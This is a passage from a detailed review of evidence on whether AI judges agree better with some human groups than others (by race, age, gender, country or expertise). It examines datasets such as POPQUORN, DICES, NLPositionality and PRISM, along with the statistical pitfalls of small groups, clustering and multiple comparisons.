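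Gordon and colleagues found that a lot of disagreement remains after removing slips. Developers had reported scores of 0.95 for detecting toxic comments, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that predicted every aggregated label correctly would score only 0.73 against individual raters' primary labels. Repeated questions are useful because a wide spread of labels on an item could reflect either a minority perspective or just noise, as Omar and colleagues point out.

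### How many labels and how many raters

A gap between two groups can also be an accident of which labels the researchers happened to collect. For independent labels, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two agreement rates is

1.96 × √( a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂ )

where a is a group's agreement rate and n its number of labels. With 200 labels per group and rates near 70%, the margin is about 9 points. An observed gap of 8 points is then compatible with no gap at all and with a gap of 17. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, a study needs about 1,300 labels from each group.

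The precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the same 400 labels are split 340 to 60, the margin grows to about 13 points, and even unlimited extra labels from the larger group would reduce it only to 12.

The formula also assumes that each label is independent, but labels from the same person aren't. Someone who likes blunt answers will disagree with a cautious judge again and again. Suppose individual raters' agreement rates with the judge vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10 points:

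| Raters per group | Labels per rater | Labels per group | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 10.7 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 9.2 points |

Ten people who label 2,000 pairs between them tell researchers slightly less about their group than 200 people who label one pair each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports the same problem in practice, where p-values rise once the analysis accounts for differences between raters, and studies need bigger budgets to reach significance.

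Labels on the same item are related too, since some items are hard for everyone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for margins of error on clustered data, and the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single labels. For group comparisons, both raters and items form clusters.

Agreement rates are easier to compare between groups if both label the same items, because the difficulty of the items then largely cancels out. If they label different items, a difference in difficulty can create a gap. Suppose the judge matches both groups on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of one group's pairs are easy but only 40% of the other's are, the agreement rates will be 84% and 72%.

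Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between more items and more labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that collecting as many as 100 labels per item can make comparisons between two models more reproducible than collecting fewer labels on more items. Having many labels per item also makes the ceiling easier to estimate, but a small set of items may not represent the range of things people ask a chatbot.

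DICES-350 has this kind of depth, but it still isn't enough. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used its 39,200 safety ratings, from 112 people who each rated 350 conversations. They correlated GPT-4's ratings with the average ratings of 10 groups defined by race and gender, with about 11 people per group. Then they shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times to see what correlations chance would produce.

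99% of the shuffled correlations for a group the size of the Latina women's fell between 0.44 and 0.64. The real correlations for all 10 groups fell within the ranges expected by chance, and Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to settle whether GPT-4 matches some groups better than others. They add that individuals' agreement with GPT-4 often varied about as much within a group as it did across the whole pool.

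### The more groups, the bigger the gap

Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict but gives the same protection. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The correction should cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they left out of the paper.

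The measured gap between the best-served and worst-served groups also tends to overstate the true gap. If ten groups have the same true agreement rate of 70% and 200 independent labels each, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest measured rates. With two groups, the average gap is under 4 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that several common measures of disparity have this upward bias, and that it is worse when some groups are small. Ordinary resampling doesn't fix the bias because it adds noise of its own.

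Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the groups' rates and subtracting the part due to sampling. For example, if the rates of groups with 200 labels each have a standard deviation of 4 points, the variance is 16. Sampling accounts for about 10.5 of that, which leaves a variance of 5.5 and a true standard deviation of about 2.3 points. When Lum and colleagues applied a full version of this correction to a dataset on income, disparities that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant.

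Leaving out small groups would reduce the noise, but it would also remove the people whom the pooled rate is most likely to hide. Merging them into larger groups can also hide them, because a group's rate is itself an average. For example, a judge might match young women and older men on 60% of labels each, and young men and older women on 80% each. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 70% for women, for men, for young people and for older people.

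### What a study has to report

A gap between groups is interpretable if the study gives:

- the number of raters and labels in each group, and whether the groups labelled the same items
- the agreement rate with individual members of each group, next to the group's ceiling, estimated from equal numbers of raters
- how consistently raters in each group answer repeated questions
- the number of contested items and how often the judge sided with each group on them
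- a margin of error that allows for clustering by rater and item
- every group comparison the researchers ran, with a correction for their number.

In an invented example, an AI judge matches 74% of group A's labels and 66% of group B's on the same 1,000 pairs. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of 5 points. The ceilings are 80% for group A and 79% for group B, and raters in both groups are equally consistent. The groups' majorities differ on 250 pairs, and the judge matches group A's majority on 185 of them. Disagreement within the groups explains at most about one point of the gap, and most of the rest comes from the judge matching group A more often when the majorities differ.

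## Offensiveness, politeness and safety ratings from known groups

Few datasets record enough about their raters to compare an AI judge's agreement across groups. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which gave detailed information about their raters.

### Who rated what

Much of the evidence by group comes from three datasets in which people rated single texts:

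| Dataset | Texts | Raters | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 8.7 |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 6.7 |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 | 123 |
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 173 | 60 to 70 |
| NLPositionality, social acceptability | 300 everyday situations | 612 | about 38 |
| NLPositionality, hate speech | 300 short texts | 484 | about 17 |

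To build POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens recruited paid raters whose sex, age and race matched the US population, and also recorded their education and occupation. Each person rated about 50 texts from 1 to 5. The researchers chose many moderately offensive comments because they expected a rater's background to matter most there.

On the same comments, Black raters' scores averaged 0.29 points higher than White raters', and Hispanic raters' averaged 0.30 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's scores hardly differed.

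DICES is closer to what an AI judge does. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations in the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. The researchers recruited US raters of different races and ages for DICES-350. The DICES-990 raters came from the United States and India, and each rated only some of the conversations.

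Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Other researchers have kept 112 or all 123, so results on DICES-350 don't always come from the same set of raters.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used unpaid volunteers from 87 countries, who took part in experiments on a website to learn how their answers compared with other people's. They reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, native language and country. Their backgrounds are the most varied of the three datasets, but the groups are very uneven in size. People who had lived longest in English-speaking countries gave 8,289 of the social acceptability labels, compared with 316 from people from the African and Islamic countries.

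### Distance from a group's average, and from its members

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, had nine models rate the POPQUORN comments and emails. The basic prompt asked how "a person" would rate the text, without saying what kind of person. For each text, the researchers averaged the ratings from each group and measured how far the model's rating was from that average, ignoring the direction. They then fitted a regression of the form

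distance = group effect + text effect + noise

The text effect allows for some texts being harder to rate than others. A group effect of 0.2 means that the model was 0.2 points further from this group's average than from White raters' average. The table gives the results for four of the models:

| Model | Black raters, offensiveness | Asian raters, offensiveness | Black raters, politeness | Asian raters, politeness |
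|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Tulu2 7B | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The standard errors are about 0.03 for offensiveness and 0.02 for politeness. On politeness, all nine models were significantly further from Black and Asian raters than from White raters. The pattern has exceptions on offensiveness, although Sun and colleagues describe it as consistent across both tasks. Six of the nine models were significantly further from Black raters than from White raters, and seven were significantly further from Asian raters, while Tulu2 7B was slightly closer to Black raters than to White raters.

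Gender mattered less. Five models' politeness ratings were closer to women's than to men's, by 0.02 to 0.07 points. On offensiveness, only one model showed a significant difference.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) used the same dataset with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It compared each model with individual people instead of group averages, using three randomly chosen ratings per text. Its regression allowed for differences between raters as well as between texts. It estimated the effects of age, gender, race, occupation and education, each with the others held constant.

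Both models' ratings were further from Black raters' than from White raters', by 0.22 and 0.19 points on offensiveness and by 0.14 and 0.15 on politeness, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.06. A gap of 0.2 would result if one rating in five were one step further from the model's. Schäfer and colleagues found no clear gap for Asian raters on either task, and none between men and women.

The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age. That is roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, which is more than the gap by race.

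Politeness ratings from people who hadn't finished high school were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from both models' ratings than those from people with more education. However, only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings came from this group. They probably came from three or four people, since each person rated about 50 emails and the researchers sampled a little under half of those.

Race, age, gender, occupation and education together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in raters' distance from the models. After the regression accounted for these attributes, individual raters' typical distances still varied with a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.32 points. A rater's group therefore does little to predict how well a model will match that rater.

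### Small groups look further away

Both studies found a gap for Black raters, but only Sun and colleagues found one for Asian raters. The likely reason is the number of raters in each average. A typical POPQUORN comment has six or seven White raters. Comments with at least one Black rater have an average of 1.6 Black raters, and those with at least one Asian rater have an average of 1.4 Asian raters.

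An average of a few people's ratings is noisier than an average of many. Suppose everyone's ratings of a comment scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, whatever their race, and the judge also rates it 2. The average of six people's ratings will typically be about 0.33 points from the judge's rating, and a single person's rating about 0.8 points from it. The judge will look almost half a point closer to the group of six than to the group of one, although the groups hold identical views.

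The effect is smaller when the judge also makes errors. Based on a calculation using POPQUORN's rater numbers and its alpha of 0.29, a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points would appear about a quarter of a point further from Black and Asian raters than from White raters, even if the groups held identical views. GPT-4's gaps on offensiveness in Sun and colleagues' results are about this size.

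Schäfer and colleagues used individual ratings, which don't have this problem, so their results are better evidence. The results support a gap for Black raters but not for Asian raters. Part of the gap for Black raters may come from disagreement among them, since any judge will be further from the ratings of a group whose members disagree more with each other. Black raters' averages vary more from comment to comment than the small number of raters would explain, while Asian raters' averages vary about as much as expected. Neither study reports an agreement ceiling for each group, which would help show whether disagreement explains part of the gap.

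The same problem affects correlations. Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each situation and correlated the averages with GPT-4's labels. They conclude that models and datasets align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. The next table shows GPT-4's correlations for social acceptability. The last column, calculated from the published counts, assumes that every group holds the same views as the White participants, that members agree with each other equally well in every group, and that each group's labels are spread at random across the 300 situations.

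| Group | Labels | GPT-4's correlation | Expected if views were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,102 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Asian | 1,160 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Black | 465 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Latino | 314 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Native American | 103 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Differences in the number of raters alone would put the first four groups in the order that Santy and colleagues found, with gaps nearly as large. The correlations are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4 favours White people's views, although the groups' views may still differ.

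The results by country are harder to explain by the number of raters. GPT-4's correlation was 0.74 both for people from English-speaking countries and for people from Confucian countries such as China, although the Confucian group gave only 528 labels. If people in every region held the same views, that many labels would produce a correlation of about 0.60. For African and Islamic countries the correlation was 0.47, while the number of raters would predict about 0.57. GPT-4 may therefore match some regions better than others, but it doesn't consistently match Western regions better than non-Western ones. The African and Islamic group also combines many countries, and its members agreed with each other less than those of any other region, with an alpha of 0.20.

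On hate speech, GPT-4's correlations were 0.39 for Asian, 0.38 for White and 0.37 for Black participants. The lead of 0.01 is far too small to mean anything, though other researchers have cited it as a finding that GPT-4 aligns best with Asian Americans. Some of the highest correlations are for groups that gave very few labels, including people in their seventies (0.85, from 24 labels) and residents of the Baltic countries (0.75, from 14 labels).

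### Comparing groups of equal size

DICES-350 avoids most of this problem because every rater rated every conversation. Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4's safety ratings with those of 112 raters and found a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating, compared with 0.51 for the median rater. GPT-4 therefore predicted the average better than a typical rater did, as one would expect from a judge that mostly picks the popular answer.

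No group stood out in their shuffling test, which also kept each group at its original size. Noise from small groups therefore affected the real and shuffled correlations equally, but the test could still have missed a difference of 0.05 or even more.

Movva and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could not predict when one group would find a conversation more unsafe than another group would. So a judge can match the pool's average rating quite well without being able to predict where its members will differ.

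### Five datasets at once

Alipour and colleagues examined which gaps are consistent across datasets. They had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash label the texts in five datasets of offensive language and hate speech, including POPQUORN and NLPositionality. The five datasets contain about 220,000 human labels. They averaged each group's labels for each text, rounded the averages, and correlated them with each model's labels.

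The only difference that appeared in all five datasets for both models was a lower correlation with Black raters than with White ones. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Dataset | White raters | Black raters | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.34 |
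| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

Other gaps changed direction between datasets. GPT-4o mini's correlation with women was higher than with men in Measuring Hate Speech but lower in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in both. Its correlation with Hispanic raters was higher than with White raters in the Social Bias Inference Corpus but lower in Measuring Hate Speech.

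The gap between Black and White raters is consistent, but its size isn't reliable. White raters outnumber Black raters in all five datasets, so their averages are less noisy. In POPQUORN, if all groups held the same views, the difference in rater numbers alone would lower the correlation from 0.67 for White raters to about 0.47 for Black raters and 0.45 for Asian raters. The observed correlations are 0.42 and 0.48. The confidence intervals don't correct for this bias towards the larger group, because they measure only random error. When Alipour and colleagues used majority votes instead of averages, the interval for the gap in POPQUORN fell to between 0.03 and 0.19.

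The researchers then looked at individual labels, using a regression to predict whether the model's label would exactly match a given person's, which it did about 60% of the time. With only the dataset and the rater's gender and ethnicity, the regression explained very little. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing the overall rate, was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added the rater's label and four other variables:

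- the difficulty of the text, measured by how evenly its raters split
- the rater's sensitivity, meaning how offensive their label was compared with other people's labels for the same text
- how close the rater's label was to the average for their gender
- how close it was to the average for their ethnicity.

The models matched people's ratings more often when the text was easy, when the rater was more sensitive and when the rater agreed with their own group. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these factors account for more of the variation than demographic traits do.

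This is true of the regression, but it doesn't show that group membership is unimportant. Most of the added variables were calculated from the same label the model had to match. Someone who gives an unusual label will be far from their group's average and will also rarely match a judge that tends to give popular answers. Some of the improvement in fit therefore comes from how the variables were calculated.

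Controlling for raters' sensitivity can also remove part of the group difference that researchers want to measure. Suppose Black raters rate a certain kind of insult as more offensive because they have more often been its target, and the judge misses it. Comparing only equally sensitive Black and White raters would hide some of the resulting gap in agreement. Controlling for difficulty is easier to defend, because it prevents a group from appearing to agree less with the judge only because its members happened to rate harder texts.

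With the extra variables, the gap for Black raters grew from a coefficient of −0.071 to −0.118. At a typical match rate of 60%, the second coefficient means the model matches Black raters about 3 percentage points less often than otherwise similar White raters. The coefficient for Asian raters was similar, at −0.127.

Two of the five datasets supply about 90% of the labels, so the combined result mostly describes those two. In one of them, 280 people gave more than 109,000 labels, about 390 each. The regression treats these labels as independent, which makes its margins of error too small and the statistical significance of these coefficients less certain than it looks.

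### The favoured group changes with the dataset

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* reaches the most reassuring conclusion, that underrepresentation of particular groups is not a substantial concern. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled texts from both POPQUORN tasks, the NLPositionality hate speech task and a set of Wikipedia comments, using three differently worded prompts.

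The researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two possible values. Here the outcome is whether the AI label equals one person's label. If p is the probability of a match, the regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × entropy + b₂ × prompt + b₃ × gender + b₄ × race + b₅ × education

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a match. A probability of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The software finds the coefficients b₀ to b₅ that make the observed matches and mismatches most likely. Each coefficient shows how the log of the odds changes with one variable while the other variables stay the same.

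Suppose the coefficient for White raters is 0.2. Being White then multiplies the odds of a match by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the match rate for other raters is 60%, their odds are 1.5, and the odds for White raters are 1.5 × 1.22 = 1.83, a probability of 65%. The judge would match White raters 5 percentage points more often than non-White raters with the same gender and education, on equally contested texts.

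Entropy measures how much raters disagree about a text. For a yes-or-no label, it is 0 if all raters agree, 0.47 if they split 90 to 10, and 1 if they split evenly. It was by far the strongest predictor of a match, as one would expect, because the more raters disagree, the fewer of them any one label can match. Removing entropy from the regression barely changed the results for demographic groups.

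They fitted a separate regression for each dataset and model. These are the groups that the models matched more often:

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality | Raters who aren't men | Non-White | No college degree |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | Raters who aren't men, for GPT-4o mini only | White | No college degree |
| POPQUORN, politeness | Raters who aren't men | White | College degree |
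| Wikipedia comments | Men | Not recorded | No significant difference |

Some of the politeness results weren't statistically significant. Within each dataset, the three models generally favoured the same groups, and the largest difference was equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.2. The researchers infer that the pattern comes from the raters or the task rather than from bias in the models.

The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Three models trained on similar text could easily share a bias, and would then favour the same group in any given dataset. The same bias could also favour different groups in different datasets. For instance, a model that is quick to call a text toxic will match whichever group does so most readily.

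A simpler explanation for the reversal on race in NLPositionality may be that the volunteers judged whether a text was hate speech, while the prompts asked the models whether it was toxic, which is a broader category. A model will answer "yes" more often to the broader question, so it will tend to match people who apply the term "hate speech" more widely.

The study also reduced race to White and non-White. In POPQUORN, this groups Black raters, who rated comments as more offensive than White raters did, with Hispanic raters, who rated them as less offensive. A judge could match one of these groups badly and the other well without much effect on the combined figure.

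### Why the findings conflict

A difference in data can't explain all the disagreement, because four of the studies used POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings:

| Study | Human reference | Black raters compared with White | Asian raters compared with White | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Group average, distance | Further for 6 of 9 models | Further for 7 of 9 models | Closer for 1 of 9 models |
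| Schäfer and colleagues | Individual rating, distance | Further for both models | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Alipour and colleagues | Group average, correlation | Lower for both models | Lower for both models | No clear gap |
| *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* | Individual rating, exact match | Not separated from other non-White raters | Not separated from other non-White raters | Higher for 1 of 3 models, with non-binary people included |

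The gap for Asian raters appears in the two studies that used group averages but not in the one that compared individual ratings and kept Asian raters separate. Noisy averages probably explain most of the gap in POPQUORN. The gap for Black raters appears with both methods and in all five of Alipour and colleagues' datasets, so it is the best-supported difference in this literature. Gender differences are small and change direction from one dataset to another.

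POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings come from only about 33 Black and 20 Asian people. Sun and colleagues' standard errors of about 0.03 don't account for how few raters there are. Schäfer and colleagues allowed for differences between raters, and their standard errors are about twice as large. DICES-350 has more labels per person but no more people, and Movva and colleagues' null result doesn't rule out a gap as small as the one Schäfer and colleagues found.

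The studies' conclusions also differ more than their numbers do. Alipour and colleagues warn of consistently worse alignment with Black people, based on a difference of about 3 percentage points in their regression. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* plays down differences of up to 5 points. Whether such a gap matters depends on how the labels are used. It would hardly affect an estimate of how much of a forum is toxic, but in a set of one million training labels, 3 points is 30,000 labels, and a reward model can learn from them if they differ in the same direction.

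Most of these studies don't report whether the models' ratings are too high or too low, since distances and match rates treat both as the same error. In POPQUORN, Black raters found comments more offensive than White raters did, and Alipour and colleagues found that models match sensitive raters more often. Together, these findings suggest that models should match Black raters better than White raters, but they match Black raters worse. Possible explanations are that Black raters find different comments offensive or that they disagree more among themselves.

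### From ratings to preferences

The effect on preference labels depends on whether Black raters find different comments offensive or just use the scale differently. If they scored every comment 0.29 points higher than White raters, both groups would still make the same choices between comments. But the average difference would also be 0.29 if Black raters scored one comment in five about 1.5 points higher and agreed with White raters on the rest. The two groups would then often disagree about which of two comments is worse.

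Researchers could check this with existing data. Someone who rates 50 comments implicitly compares 1,225 pairs, and a DICES-350 rater 61,075 pairs of conversations. Researchers could calculate how often the judge orders a pair the same way as the rater, leaving out ties, and then compare groups. This would remove the effect of differences in how people use the scale. It would also avoid group averages, so small groups wouldn't look further from the judge just because they are small. None of these studies reports this figure.

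Even that would not be a preference between two responses. POPQUORN's texts are Reddit comments and office emails, while preference pairs are usually two answers to the same request, often both polite and harmless. The models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may match the groups differently.

DICES comes closest to the choices that developers make. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority view of the DICES-350 raters with the judgments of safety experts, and the two differed on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert called the reply unsafe while most raters called it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. An AI judge that always followed the raters' majority would therefore agree with the experts on 66% of conversations, and most of its errors would be calling replies safe that the experts considered unsafe.

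## Response preferences from known groups

The most direct way to learn which groups an AI judge agrees with is to have people of known background choose between AI responses, then have the judge choose between the same responses. Researchers have collected such human choices on a large scale, but they have rarely had an AI judge choose between the same responses.

### Four datasets of choices

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They matched samples from the UK and the US to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, and set up 33 national samples elsewhere. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated each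 answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. They hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters pick the best of four responses. Some opening prompts are set in advance, and raters write the others and all follow-up messages.

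For HUMAINE, Prolific researchers Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) had people in the US and UK chat with two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. After at least three turns, each person named the better model or called it a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities.

The MultiPref dataset records its raters' expertise. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset to train reward models, each pair of responses has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

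| Dataset | Raters | Recorded background | Choices | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, country and others | 27,172 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Age, gender, ethnicity, country | 233,319 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the US and UK | Age, ethnicity, politics | About 24,000 | 1 |
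| MultiPref | 227 | Expertise | About 41,800 | 4 |

### How far the groups' choices differ

Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by how often people preferred them, then ranked them again within each group. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven places in Asia. Some of this movement is noise. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could rank highly.

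They also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. In the US data, panels of 100 White people tended to choose models that suited the whole population better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but these choices left non-White participants worse off. No model satisfied most people, and even the most popular one was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three random others.

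In HUMAINE, model rankings varied most with raters' age. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

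Rank changes can make differences in preference look larger than they are. Petrova and colleagues estimate the chance that a rater prefers model A to model B as

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where η is A's advantage over B and ν sets how common ties are. The advantage is the difference in the models' general popularity plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Suppose η is 0.05 for younger people and −0.05 for older people, and about 10% of comparisons are ties. Younger people then choose A 47% of the time and B 43%, and older people do the reverse. The models swap places, although only about 4 or 5 choices in 100 have changed. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, so small shifts like this can move a model several places.

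Preferences also differ by language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear winner in the pooled votes but did much worse in some languages. Protecting the worst-served language group required spreading the recommendation over four models.

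For Community Alignment, the best evidence on differences comes from a separate survey that Zhang and colleagues ran with the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples from the same five countries and 15,000 people in total. Each person chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers prepared one response to lean towards each end of a value scale, such as religious tradition versus secular reason, and one to be balanced. Most people's average choices were near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers leaning in each direction, so a person's country is a weak guide to which response they will prefer.

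Few studies describe what a group likes about the responses it chooses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used a language model to summarise the choices of two PRISM groups that Kirk and colleagues had identified as unusual. One group seemed to want shorter answers, while the other often wanted more detail. But the summaries are based on 30 pairs for the first group and 80 for the second.

### Different preferences don't imply unequal agreement

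All of this shows that groups of people prefer different responses. Whether AI labels match one group better is a separate question. The answer depends on how often the judge sides with each group on contested items:

gap in agreement = d × (2w − 1)

where d is the share of pairs on which the majorities differ, and w is the share of those on which the judge picks the first group's choice. With d at 20%, the gap is zero if w is 50%, 10 points if w is 75% and 20 points if w is 100%. Data on human groups can supply d, but finding w requires labels from the judge on the same pairs.

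Only two studies appear to have measured this gap in response preferences by having both groups label the same pairs, and both compare experts with non-experts. Two others report agreement by language or community, but each group judged different texts. No study appears to have compared an unconditioned judge's agreement across ages, genders, ethnic groups, religions or political affiliations, although PRISM, Community Alignment and HUMAINE together record all of these attributes.

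The researchers who used AI judges with these datasets had other aims. Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the conversations by topic and difficulty, but did not have it predict the winners. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) tested judges on PRISM after telling them about the rater. Omar and colleagues tested whether AI judges could replace one of MultiPref's raters, but pooled the experts with the crowdworkers.

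### Experts and lay users

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answers to questions in their own fields, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The researchers then recruited ten lay users per field through Prolific to judge the same pairs.

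The study's abstract reports 68% agreement with dietitians and 64% with psychologists. Those figures come from a prompt telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field. With the ordinary prompt, agreement with the experts was 4 points lower:

| Raters | Agreement, ordinary prompt | 95% interval for 25 items | Agreement, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 45% to 80% | 68% |
| Lay users, dietetics | 80% | 61% to 91% | 76% |
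| Psychologists | 60% | 41% to 77% | 64% |
| Lay users, mental health | 80% | 61% to 91% | 76% |

The intervals are calculated from the published rates and are much wider than the study's own statistics imply. Szymanski and colleagues report a significant difference between experts and lay users (p < 0.0001). However, every rate in the table is a multiple of 4%, as would happen if there were 25 items with one combined human label each. In that case, the gaps are only four items in dietetics and five in mental health, and such a low p-value is possible only if the test treated the ten raters' answers to each question as independent evidence.

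A fairer test uses only the pairs where the experts' label differs from the lay users'. The evidence for a gap is strongest if there were only four such pairs in dietetics and five in mental health, and GPT-4 matched the lay users on all of them. A judge that picked sides at random would produce a split at least that lopsided 12.5% of the time in dietetics and 6% in mental health. Combining the fields lowers the p-value to 0.004 in this best case, but the combined result would not be significant at the 5% level if the two groups differed on 19 or more of the 50 pairs.

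Disagreement among the experts doesn't explain their low agreement with GPT-4. Pairs of dietitians agreed 75% of the time and pairs of psychologists 72%, so a judge that followed the majority on every item could have matched individual experts at least that often. The study doesn't report how often lay users agreed with each other. If they agreed more often than the experts did, that would explain some of the gap between the two groups' agreement with GPT-4.

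The raters' explanations suggest what they disagreed about. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. The psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client, and one objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. A dietitian rejected an answer for failing to warn someone with diabetes about the ketogenic diet, the kind of problem GPT-4 often missed.

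*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate these two kinds of disagreement. The researchers had 21 AI judges compare pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 qualities such as specificity and empathy. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which qualities mattered most, as in a dispute over whether detail helps a patient. But judges who chose different winners agreed only 64% of the time on which response was more factually accurate. That disagreement is more like the one between GPT-4 and the dietitians, who caught errors it overlooked.

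Cao and colleagues estimated how much each quality counted towards a dataset's labels, and 256 labels per dataset were enough to improve the judges' agreement with the dataset's labels. They didn't divide human raters into groups, but estimating the weights separately for psychologists and lay users would show whether the groups value different things and which group the judge resembles.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports a more precise comparison of three AI judges with an expert majority and a crowd majority, using a preregistered prediction and method. All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 percentage points. For two of the judges, the confidence interval touches zero, but they met the study's standard because of a second preregistered measure. The paper also refers to an effect of 5 to 7 points, apparently on the items where a judge picked the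 same response regardless of the order in which the responses were shown.

The two studies found gaps in the same direction, consistent with Bavaresco and colleagues' finding that models' ratings correlate better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. The size of the gap is much less certain. The gap of 16 to 20 points in Szymanski and colleagues' study comes from an older judge and only 25 items per field, chosen to require professional knowledge. In *Whose Gold?*, two measurement choices unrelated to who the humans were changed the judges' results by more than the gap.

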